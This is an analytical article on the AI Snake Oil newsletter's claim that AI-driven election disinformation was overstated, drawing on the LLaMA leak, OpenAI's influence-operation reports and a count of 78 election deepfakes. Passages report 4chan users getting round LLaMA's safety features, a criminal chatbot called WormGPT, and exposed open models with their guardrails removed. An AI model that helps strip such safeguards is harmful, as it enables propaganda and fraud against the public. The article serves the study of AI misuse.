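# AI Snake Oil on generative AI, disinformation and elections

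## The newsletter and its first prediction, March 2023

AI Snake Oil was a newsletter about artificial intelligence by two Princeton University computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They launched it in 2022, according to AI Engineer's short profile, *AI Snake Oil*. Narayanan is a professor and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Kapoor is a doctoral candidate. They set out to expose existing uses of AI that were dubious or harmful, and in September 2024 they published a book with the same title. On 9 September 2025 they renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology because they wanted to write more about AI's medium-term future and less about its present effects.

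Between March 2023 and December 2024, the two wrote several times about the fear that AI would flood politics with convincing lies, which they thought was overstated. They still thought so when they announced the newsletter's new name, writing in AI as Normal Technology that AI manipulation of elections was among the widely predicted risks that "have not materialized".

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model (LLM) is a generative system trained on text, such as those behind chatbots. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model outside its maker's control. By December 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor used "misinformation" to mean outright false information, not slanted framing of true facts. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads with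 intent to deceive. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shift opinion in a target population. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines the term regardless of whether the message is true.

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor later used the word for any AI-made political content. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for instance by cutting, slowing down or relabelling real footage. The distribution bottleneck is the claim that the hard part of disinformation is getting people to see it, not making it. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, says that generative AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". Demand for misinformation is people's readiness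 to seek out and share false claims that fit what they already believe. The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated.

### The leak of LLaMA

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a family of four language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The models ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size, and that the largest was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind. Training the largest model took about three weeks on 2,048 high-end graphics processors, while the 13-billion version could run on one. Anyone who had the files could therefore use a model without the computing power needed to train it.

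Meta meant to give the LLaMA files only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a download that passes between users' own computers. Meta asked for the link to be removed, but Siegel (2023) found in *‘RedPilled AI’* that by then 4chan users were sharing tutorials on how to set up the model and get round its safety features.

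The alarm that followed the leak echoed earlier concerns about misuse. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, warning that people could use it to generate masses of false messages. It kept the successors, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, on its own servers, where it could filter what users did, and The Decoder contrasted this caution with Meta's loss of control. After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, quoted in Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, told people to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts".

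The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made the fullest public case for a surge in disinformation shortly after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, he wrote that Russian troll farms spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election, whereas a custom-trained language model now cost less than $500,000 to own outright, and the price was falling. He also answered the objection that such models make things up. He argued that Russian "firehose" propaganda works by volume and by spreading uncertainty, so an unreliable text generator serves its makers as well as a reliable one, and possibly better.

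Goldstein and colleagues, from OpenAI, Georgetown and Stanford, were more guarded about timing but had "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations. They expected cheaper text to draw in new propagandists and help existing ones write more like their targets. They could already point to trials. A Harvard medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Another team sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics and just as often on others. One researcher had published more than 30,000 generated posts on 4chan.

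### The argument

Ten days after Meta's announcement, Narayanan and Kapoor asked in AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* whether the predicted wave would now arrive. They doubted it. Models "only slightly less capable" than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, they wrote, and warnings of malicious use had been around for as long. Yet they knew of no documented case of such use apart from a research study.

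The word "slightly" seems to understate the gap between GPT-J and LLaMA, which weakens that silence as evidence. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters. The largest LLaMA beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on all seven common-sense tests for which Touvron and colleagues had scores for both. Size is a poor measure of ability, since LLaMA was smaller than GPT-3, but a propagandist who had found GPT-J too clumsy to use in 2021 might well have reconsidered in 2023.

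Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unlikely that malicious misuse was going unreported, because people were reporting so much misuse of another sort. Students were cheating on homework. Bot-written submissions had overrun a science-fiction magazine and a question-and-answer site, the news site CNET had published investment advice full of errors, and a university had sent out a machine-written condolence message after a shooting. They defined malicious misuse as intended to harm the recipient, whereas the people responsible for these cases wanted to save time or make money. The distinction mattered to them because non-malicious misuse does not need an open model. OpenAI can train ChatGPT to refuse to write misinformation, but it cannot stop a student from asking for an essay.

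To explain the missing wave, Narayanan and Kapoor turned to the philosopher Seth Lazar, who had suggested that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. If lies were already cheap, making them cheaper would change little. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in two words and offered no data on what operations cost or how they spend their money. Even if cost does not limit states that already run such operations, it may limit others. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made this counterargument in *Political Disinformation and AI*, writing that each US national election since 2016 had drawn in one more country trying to influence it and that falling prices would let more take part.

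Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that a lower risk of misuse would count in favour of releasing models openly, but they took no position on whether companies should do so. They warned against accepting "evidence-free claims of misuse" as grounds for secrecy, since the companies making those claims profit from keeping their models closed. They asked the firms that host LLMs to publish audits of abuse, and social media platforms to measure how much LLM-written misinformation they carry. They returned to the question of release a year later in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), with Lazar among their co-authors.

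They also made an exception to their scepticism in the reading list at the end. They noted that a personalised conversation can persuade far better than a single untargeted message, and that this ability, more than cheap text, was "probably the biggest threat from LLMs" for both disinformation and fraud. Later experiments on persuasive chatbots have tested that idea. Even in 2023 it limited the argument from cost, because nobody can afford to employ a human to chat privately with every voter.

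### The test

Narayanan and Kapoor said they could be wrong and named Marcus as someone likely to have good counterarguments. They wrote that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious misuse stayed "conspicuously absent in the next few months". After the software engineer Grady Booch pointed to criminals who were trying out ChatGPT for writing malware, they conceded in an update to the post that real attacks with such malware, or more misuse of this kind through open models than through ChatGPT, would count against open release.

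Reports of misuse did follow. By June, Siegel had described how 4chan users substantially altered LLaMA within two weeks of the leak and built chatbots that produced antisemitic claims or played racist caricatures. In the same week, two US senators wrote to Meta about the leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, reproduces their letter, which discusses at length what spammers and criminals might do. The actual use of LLaMA it cites is modest, as people had used the model to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, appeared in July. According to Unit 42, a threat-research group, it was reportedly built on GPT-J, which the authors had cited as a model that had not been abused.

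None of this amounted to an influence operation or a tidal wave, but there were some reports. AI Snake Oil had not specified how many months it meant, or whether a scam tool and a propaganda campaign would count equally, so a reader could take the summer of 2023 as evidence for either side.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

The Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik asked the authors whether malicious use might just be harder to spot than homework cheating or the flood of submissions to the magazine. He compared the problem to one in wildlife biology, where researchers give more weight to each sighting of an elusive species. The authors published his question with their answer.

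The biologists' correction shows why this matters for the authors' test. If observers detect a fraction *p* of all cases and see *n* of them, the estimated total is *n*/*p*. When *n* is zero, the estimate is zero whatever the value of *p*, so the correction doesn't help. We can still calculate how likely a zero would be. With *N* independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If there were 50 operations, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.5% if each had a 10% chance of coming to light, but about 61% if each had a 1% chance. These figures are only illustrative, but the argument from absence depends on *p*, and the flooded magazine provides a value of *p* for people who were barely hiding.

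The authors replied that the idea was theoretically possible but implausible. They said that software that recognises LLM-written text often misjudges single items but works much better in the aggregate, and that anyone who took the trouble to evade it might find it cheaper to write the text by hand.

The statistical part of this is sound within limits. An analyst who knows how often a classifier errs in each direction can correct for the errors and estimate what share of a large set of posts was machine-generated. But the estimate becomes less reliable when the true share is small compared with the false alarms, and it includes harmless machine text. Somebody also has to run the classifier on the platforms' data and publish the result, which the authors were still asking platforms to do. Goldstein and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They thought the list of known influence operations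 was already an undercount before LLMs, and investigators had often caught campaigns by finding identical text across many accounts, which a language model can avoid by wording every post differently.

Readers made the same point in comments under the AI as Normal Technology post. One objected that the test ignored undetected operations, which would be the vast majority. Another had heard from Central and South Americans in the United States how much false material reaches them, and doubted that people in the West who belong to no minority see how much there is.

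Later evidence on open models somewhat supports Salganik but doesn't settle the matter. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open models that people were running on internet-accessible machines, Reuters reported. Variants of Meta's Llama made up a significant portion, and in hundreds of instances someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade compared this unwatched capacity to an "iceberg", according to Carrier Management (2026). This shows there is plenty of room for unseen misuse, but how much of it is political propaganda remains unknown.

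### The spam analogy

To support Lazar's point, Narayanan and Kapoor had added a comparison with spam. They suggested that the hard part for a spammer is probably finding the few people who will fall for the emails, not writing them. They relied on a well-known paper by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, which Popular Science summarised when it appeared, in *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012).

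Sending an email costs almost nothing, but working on a person who replies takes time, and most people who reply are false positives who never pay. Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that an absurd story about a Nigerian fortune drives away everyone except the most gullible, which makes each reply more likely to come from someone who will pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim is worth $1,000 and each reply costs $20 of effort. A plausible email that brings 1,000 replies and 10 victims earns $10,000 but costs $20,000, a loss of $10,000. An absurd one that brings 50 replies and 5 victims earns $5,000 and costs $1,000, a profit of $4,000.

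Jenna Burrell, a researcher who had spent years studying West African internet use, objected that Herley's paper rested on thought experiments. Herley assumed that scammers did not need to mention Nigeria because they could easily collect money through another country, but Burrell said they could not. The scammers' stories had also become more plausible over time, whereas Herley's theory implied the opposite. Burrell told Willamette Week's *Hotseat* that she did her fieldwork in internet cafés in Accra, Ghana, in 2004 and 2010, and that most of the scammers she met there were young men posing as women in search of a husband. Her fieldwork was not a direct study of Nigerian fortune letters either, but unlike Herley's model, it drew on evidence from people who ran scams.

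Narayanan and Kapoor added her objections to the post and called them a compelling reason not to rely on Herley's analysis of scams originating in Nigeria. The copy on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, still has the analogy without the correction. Lazar's claim about influence operations did not depend on Herley, so it still stood, but it had less support and still no figures to back it.

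Herley's model could in any case also be used against the authors' argument. The absurd email is more profitable because talking to people who reply is expensive, and a chatbot can do the talking. If that cost falls from $20 to 50 cents in the example above, the plausible email makes a profit of $9,500, against $4,975 for the absurd one. Scammers could then send believable emails and pursue everyone who answered, which is close to the danger the authors had set apart as an exception.

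## Why the authors put distribution above production

Kapoor and Narayanan explained their reasons in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 16 June 2023, three months after the LLaMA post. Much of the essay covers uses that aren't meant to harm, such as beauty filters, personalised advertising and chatbots that might calm online arguments, because they thought critics of AI focused too much on malice. For malicious uses, they asked whether generative AI gives bad actors a new capability or only makes an old one cheaper.

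### Four malicious uses

AI Snake Oil accepted that AI makes false text, images and video cheaper to produce, and that it may help propagandists sound natural in another culture. But it argued that getting a falsehood into people's feeds still cost far more than making it, and that AI had not reduced this larger cost. The only reference it gave for this claim was its own March post, which had no figures.

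Kapoor and Narayanan reasoned similarly about spear phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts in order to steal personal or financial information. Language models write such messages well. But studies of the danger tended to count a click as a success, and the two pointed out that a click had not been enough for 15 years, because browsers and operating systems provide protection after it. Mail filters also check the sender and the link or attachment, so varying the wording helps an attacker only slightly.

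Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about non-consensual intimate images than about disinformation. As of 2019, 96% of the deepfakes shared online were pornographic, and over 90% of the victims were women. Photoshop had long made fake pictures possible, but deepfake video was prohibitively expensive until people could make it on a laptop. A single image can humiliate its subject or give a blackmailer leverage even if it never goes viral.

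Voice cloning was the clearest example of a new capability. Earlier tools could not imitate a person in real time, and several newer tools needed only a minute of recorded speech. One employee transferred €220,000 to a foreign account because he thought his boss had authorised it. An elderly couple paid 21,000 Canadian dollars towards the legal fees of a son they believed was in trouble.

AI as Normal Technology calls this comparison a four-factor test for deciding which malicious uses deserve attention first. The essay presents it as a table in which a fuller row means that AI can do more harm and new defences are more urgent. In the text, the two compare malicious uses by how much AI saves, whether it adds anything new, whether a fake has to spread before it hurts anyone, and how well existing defences work.

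| Malicious use | Cheaper with AI? | New capability? | Harmful only if it spreads? | Existing defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Yes | Little, perhaps better cultural fluency | Yes | Fact-checking and platform rules, which platforms were relaxing |
| Spear phishing | Yes | No | Yes | Effective |
| Intimate images | Yes | Deepfake video on a laptop | No | Too slow, and costly for victims |
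| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Real-time imitation | No | Incomplete; call filtering and public education could help |

Kapoor and Narayanan judged fake intimate images and voice scams to be worse than disinformation because AI had made a difference to both, and because one fake sent to one person can cause harm. They conceded in a note that the danger of small-scale voice scams was debatable, but expected them to succeed more often than phishing.

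For disinformation, "distribution" means reaching a large audience, whereas for phishing it means getting a message past a filter to a particular person. A scam call also has to get through to its victim, and Kapoor and Narayanan suggested better filtering of such calls. The difference between voice scams and phishing seems to be that telephones have weaker defences than email.

The line between a new capability and a lower cost is also not very firm. They listed deepfake video as a new capability because it used to be expensive. By that standard, a chatbot that argues privately with each of a million voters is a new capability too. In March they had called personalised persuasion probably the biggest threat from LLMs, but they left it out of the essay's discussion of disinformation. A reader of AI as Normal Technology raised this objection, writing that AI brings propaganda close to one-to-one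 personalisation and lets it respond to each recipient. The reader cited Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled voters for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, as a precedent, but offered no evidence that its targeting had won votes.

### The fake Pentagon explosion

In May 2023 someone posted an AI-generated picture on Twitter and claimed it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into one another, and Arlington County's fire department and others soon debunked it. It still caused a brief panic and affected the stock market.

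Kapoor and Narayanan used the hoax as their main example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but they attributed very little of its success to AI and blamed "Twitter wrecking a critical integrity feature of the platform". The account had a blue check, which Twitter had once reserved for people and organisations whose identity it had confirmed and now sold by subscription. The check made the account look like a news organisation, and several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers then reposted the picture. Without AI, they argued, the hoaxer could have used Photoshop or an old photograph of a bombing, or paid a digital artist for ten minutes' work and got something much more convincing.

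This argument is persuasive about the picture itself, since a crude fake was enough and better ones were available without AI. It is less persuasive that AI made no difference to the hoaxer. Anyone can trace an old photograph with a reverse image search, and a hired artist would be a witness to the hoax. If the hoaxer acted on a whim, saving a few minutes could have decided whether the hoax happened at all.

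The badge also complicates the idea that distribution is the bottleneck, because it made distribution cheaper. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a hoaxer spends $50 making a picture and $1,000 spreading it. AI that makes the picture for free saves about 5% of the total. If a paid badge cuts the cost of spreading it to $10, the same AI saves about 83%. Cheap production therefore matters more on a platform that also sells credibility cheaply, so the badge and the image generator may have reinforced each other.

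Kapoor and Narayanan applied the same reasoning to the coming election. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, had released an attack ad with AI images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former government adviser on infectious diseases. They wrote that false narratives had long been part of political speech. They expected many more deepfakes in 2024 but wrote that if these reached voters, a major reason would be that YouTube, Instagram and other platforms had withdrawn protections against misinformation.

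### Watermarks, provenance labels and detectors

Many people hoped to deal with fakes by marking or detecting AI output. In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that such measures "won't work, and they solve a non-problem". The second claim follows from distribution being the bottleneck, since a fake does the same harm whether or not its maker used AI. They gave the example of a fake video of the president, which would be just as harmful if it were made with an actor in a very good mask.

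They had separate reasons for thinking that each technique would fail:

- **Provenance labels** certify where an image or video came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity had launched a standard for them, but bad actors can ignore it, and few others had adopted it in four years of development. One study found that people sometimes disbelieved honest media because it lacked a label.
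- **Watermarks** are patterns that people cannot perceive but software can detect. They are accurate, but anyone who runs an open model can remove the watermarking feature, or use a model such as LLaMA to rephrase watermarked text from a better one.
- **Classifiers** look for statistical traces of AI in unmarked material. OpenAI's own text classifier missed about three-quarters of AI-written text. Image classifiers worked better, but Kapoor and Narayanan expected them to fail as generators improved, and saw no obvious place to draw the line between a retouched photograph and a synthetic one.

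They added that detectors were already hurting people. A student at the University of California, Davis, had panic attacks after a professor wrongly accused them of cheating.

In March, Narayanan and Kapoor had relied on the aggregate accuracy of classifiers to answer Salganik's question about unseen misuse. The two positions are compatible up to a point. If a classifier flags a share *s* of AI-written posts, a share *f* of human ones and a share *r* of all posts, the true share of AI-written posts is (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). If *s* is 25%, close to the performance of OpenAI's tool, *f* is 5% and *r* is 7%, the estimate is 10%, even though the classifier misses three-quarters of AI-written posts.

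But the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate, *f*, and the detection rate, *s*. If *f* is really 6%, the estimate falls to about 5%. If propagandists paraphrase their posts so that the tool catches only 15% of them, the true share is 20%. An analyst can measure *s* on ordinary chatbot text, but not on text from people trying to evade detection, who were the people Salganik had asked about. The essay's advice that platforms should publish how much synthetic media they carry would run into a similar problem if image detectors eventually fail, as predicted.

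Kapoor and Narayanan preferred to strengthen defences against the distribution of disinformation. Their main proposal was a shared database of fingerprints, short codes computed from images and videos that fact-checkers had identified as real, fake or deceptive. A platform could then label or remove a known fake as soon as someone uploaded a copy. They also wanted platforms to require labels on synthetic content. They suggested making AI companies bear some of the cost through higher taxes and direct funding, as Facebook had funded StopNCII, a service that helps victims get intimate images taken down.

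Fingerprints would work best against hoaxes that circulate for weeks. The Pentagon picture did its damage before a fact-checker could have entered it in a database. An image generator can also produce a new variant for every post, so easy production could weaken this defence too. Mandatory labels share a weakness with provenance standards, since propagandists will not label their own fakes.

### What influence operations have used AI for

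Since 2024, OpenAI has published case studies of covert operations that used its models, which provide some evidence on whether distribution is the bottleneck. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which announced the first set, reported that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told NPR, in a report carried by LAist, that AI helped with volume and translation but not with getting content "in front of people in a way that seems credible". This is nearly the same as *AI Snake Oil*'s claim that distribution is the bottleneck. OpenAI has an interest in making the risks of its product look small, but the later cases mostly support the claim.

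One Russian operation, which promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute, barely needed AI to produce its main content. According to OpenAI, its models had not written the articles on the institute's website, many of which were copies of real academic work. The operators used ChatGPT largely to write comments promoting the institute. They already had free content and tried to use AI to get it seen, but most of the posts received few views. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of level three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation reaches.

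Other operators also asked AI for help with distribution. OpenAI found that a pro-Russian group asked ChatGPT for Google advertisements for its news brand, Newstop Africa, and for promotional articles that listed the brand beside legitimate outlets. Google would still charge to show an advertisement written by AI. The operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) went further, requesting code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms, and using invented personas to encourage an influencer who was already criticising the United States.

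AI can now reduce the labour of distribution by automating accounts, but easier posting did not bring much attention. OpenAI found no evidence of "meaningful breakout" by a Chinese-origin operation that campaigned against American data centres. A connected cluster spread false claims about leaked ChatGPT data on a single platform, where most of its posts drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI put that cluster in the lowest category.

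An Iranian operation did considerably better. OpenAI exposed the network, which it called "Bogus Bylines", in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October 2026. The operators had invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), they instructed ChatGPT in Persian to polish the English, adapt each article to a publication's submission rules, write to editors and make up biographies.

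The articles by the fabricated journalists were largely commentary. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes*, contains a misleading word, since i24NEWS describes the arguments as often nuanced and not uniformly hostile to Israel. One article criticised the Israeli minister Itamar Ben Gvir while supporting Israel's security. Such an article would not count as misinformation under the definition Narayanan and Kapoor later adopted, because the false part was the byline.

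AI does appear to have made distribution easier here. An editor who accepts an article gives its writer a free audience, and the editor decides largely by reading, so better prose and a well-aimed pitch can help a writer reach more people. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI had made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled more with this a few years ago. Kapoor and Narayanan had allowed for such a gain when they mentioned cultural fluency, but they treated it as an aid to producing content and did not consider that it might also help get that content published.

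The operation gained more from AI in quality than in quantity. A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than two a week, which a small team could write by hand. OpenAI compared the fake journalists to "Alice Donovan", a persona that a Russian campaign had created by 2017. Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the company said the operation closely resembled complex ones from before AI.

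It is hard to say how many people read the articles. One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook and about 355,000 on X, but few followers of any page see a given article. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of the articles. Others appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can post without an editor's review. OpenAI rated the campaign four out of six. Antoniuk reported that the operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The operators thus reached far more people through editors than through their own accounts, with the same tool.

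An earlier Iranian operation posted AI-written articles on five websites, some of which Microsoft had already exposed, and comments through more than a dozen fake personas on X, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024). The 2026 operators instead reached people through outlets that already had readers.

The widest-reaching operation OpenAI had found by October 2026 relied even less on AI and got its reach from impersonation and an old national grievance. Russian operatives said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, the Polish press picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. NPR found that the operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes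 were a minority of their work.

### Cheap reach on algorithmic feeds

Editors and badges matter less on a platform that chooses posts for its users. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point about entertainment in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, writing that on TikTok "it only matters what the content is, not who created it". If synthetic videos hold people's attention, the platform will probably recommend them, and some already had tens of millions of views. Kapoor and Narayanan did not apply the point to disinformation, where it would have weakened their case.

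On such a feed, production and distribution are no longer separate costs. If a video costs *c* to make and a fraction *q* of videos take off without paid promotion, each success costs *c*/*q* on average. If one video in 500 takes off, a success costs $10,000 at $20 a video and $1,000 at $2 a video. Reach then costs a tenth as much, even though distribution is no more efficient (*q* is unchanged). The saving shrinks if viewers tire of near-identical videos or if the platform removes them.

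Before the 2026 midterm elections, The New York Times counted at least 304 TikTok accounts that shared videos of AI-generated Trump supporters (*Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, republished in The Star, 2026). Many used identical scripts. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all told viewers that anyone who supported Trump had "just made a friend". One account posted 37 videos and changed its avatar's appearance six times. The co-founder of an AI advertising company estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 to generate.

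Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views, which are large audiences for unknown accounts with no apparent newsroom or advertising budget. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the same approach on TikTok, Instagram and X, where people used AI-generated women posing as soldiers, truckers and police officers to build "surging audiences" and tried to make money from them.

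These figures describe the most successful accounts, so we can't tell from them how often a video failed, which is what *q* measures. The Star also notes that bots may have inflated the engagement, although researchers thought from the comments that many viewers took the avatars for real people. Trump also helped at least one account by reposting its content. Nobody has compared the avatars with human influencers reading the same scripts, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to their reach.

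Their purpose is uncertain too. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, reported "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that spammers were chasing engagement. It began removing the accounts. Outside experts could not tell whether a content farm, a foreign government or someone running an experiment was behind them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that educates people about AI, thought the makers wanted to create a false impression of majority opinion. A spammer could create the same impression without meaning to, because the feed rewards political videos that get attention, whether or not their maker cares about politics.

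## The count of 78 election deepfakes

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued from reasoning and a handful of examples. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying false content. That December, after a year of elections, Kapoor and Narayanan published a count in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* and asked whether the Forum's forecast or their own fit the facts better.

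AI Snake Oil analysed all 78 entries in the WIRED AI Elections Project, a database in which the technology magazine WIRED collected known uses of AI to create political content during elections around the world in 2024. Some entries were not deepfakes in the usual sense, since the project also recorded chatbots that gave voters wrong answers.

### Intent and replacement cost

For each entry, Kapoor and Narayanan recorded what the AI was used for and judged whether anyone meant to deceive. They classed fake media of a candidate saying something the candidate never said as deceptive. Their non-deceptive category covered parody, satire, chatbot errors and open uses such as translating a speech into a language the candidate doesn't speak. To their surprise, 39 of the 78 cases involved no deceptive intent.

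Campaigning was the most common non-deceptive use. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for it in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they apparently meant to improve their materials rather than mislead voters. Kapoor and Narayanan thought a few deepfakes had done some good. Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to present news that might have exposed a human presenter to government retribution. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages and used a clone of his voice to read them to voters.

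For the other 39 cases, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. Each estimate was a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database featured a hired stage actor and had been listed as AI by mistake.

The essay's introduction originally stated that most AI use was not deceptive, but 39 out of 78 is only half. Kapoor and Narayanan published a correction, adding that the non-deceptive share is 39 out of 74 if four deepfake videos of politicians that criminals had used for financial scams are excluded. They considered scams a separate problem, with different stakes and remedies. All four videos had been counted as deceptive, so excluding them leaves 35 deceptive cases (47%) and 39 non-deceptive ones (53%). This majority is thin, because reclassifying two of the non-deceptive cases as deceptive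 would make the two groups equal again.

Another reader might well classify some of the 78 deepfakes differently, because intent is a matter of judgement and the essay reports no check by independent coders. The categories also leave out a good deal of persuasion. In Indonesia, AI-generated cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused by critics of human rights abuses, who won the presidency. A likeable cartoon states nothing false, so it isn't misinformation under the essay's definition, but it might win more votes than a lie. A footnote describes the avatars as a long-standing type of propaganda that would have cost very little with or without AI.

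### The Biden robocall and the Swift fans

Kapoor and Narayanan used two famous cases to show how ordinary methods could have done the same job as AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, asking them not to vote in the state's primary. Kapoor and Narayanan had treated real-time voice cloning as a new capability in 2023, but this call played a fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily. Regulators had long had rules against such calls, whatever technology was used. It was also unclear how many people believed that the president was phoning them personally to keep them from voting.

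A New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes at a cost of $1, according to *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), a review by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The authors' argument holds up well in this case. An impersonator might have charged a few hundred times as much, but that is still a trivial sum for a political consultant, and the one who hired the magician later faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Even with AI, the consultant had to pay an accomplice to make the recording, and the authorities found out who it was.

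In their other example, Donald Trump shared a set of images on his platform, Truth Social, implying that Taylor Swift had endorsed him and that her fans were flocking to his rallies. Many showed AI-generated women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, but two were real photographs of a Trump supporter who was also a Swift fan. Another showed Swift in front of an American flag with a caption urging people to vote for Trump. Kapoor and Narayanan could not tell whether its maker had used AI or other software.

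They pointed out that anyone could have added an endorsement to an existing picture of Swift. To get pictures of her fans supporting Trump, a campaign could hand out free T-shirts at a rally and photograph the people wearing them. Those photographs would be misleading about how many of her fans backed him, but they would show real people who had agreed to wear the shirts. They would also take some organising, whereas the AI images needed no rally or willing fans.

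The post also shows how hard it is to assign one intent to each case. The collage of AI-generated fans carried a "satire" label, and the study's rule exempts satire. Trump then used the same pictures to suggest real support. A single database entry can therefore cover both a joke by the person who made an image and a deception by the person who spread it. The pictures reached an audience through Trump's own following, which fits the post's argument that distribution is the bottleneck.

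### How common were cheap fakes?

Propagandists were still using ordinary methods in 2024, as we would expect if those methods work as well as AI. One video used actors to accuse Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, of a hit-and-run. Tuquero reports that analysts traced it to a Russian network called Storm-1516. Someone also slowed down a video of Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi.

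The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites three comparisons of fakes made with and without AI. In the News Literacy Project's collection of misinformation about the US election, cheap fakes outnumbered AI-generated content seven to one. An Indian fact-checker had reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. The essay doesn't give the counts behind these ratios, so it is hard to know how much finding a few dozen more fakes would change them.

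Other figures from 2024 are consistent with this. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated, though Meta had an interest in a low number and the total included misinformation on every subject. Purdue University researchers built a separate database of political deepfakes and found that satire was the most common purpose, ahead of harming someone's reputation.

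Fact-checkers can usually prove that a clip is a cheap fake by finding the original footage. Wholly synthetic images have no original, so fact-checkers may have missed some, which would inflate the ratios of cheap fakes to deepfakes. The ratios are also based on the number of items, not views. But only a great many missed deepfakes could overturn a ratio of seven to one, and the comparison is probably the best evidence in the essay that propagandists in 2024 did not depend on AI.

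### Cases nobody noticed

In the comments on Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter post, a reader who contributed to WIRED objected that they had drawn a definitive conclusion from a tiny sample of AI content that people already knew about. The contributor wrote that people make AI content every day that nobody recognises. Matthew Salganik raised the same question in 2023, and it affects both of the study's main results.

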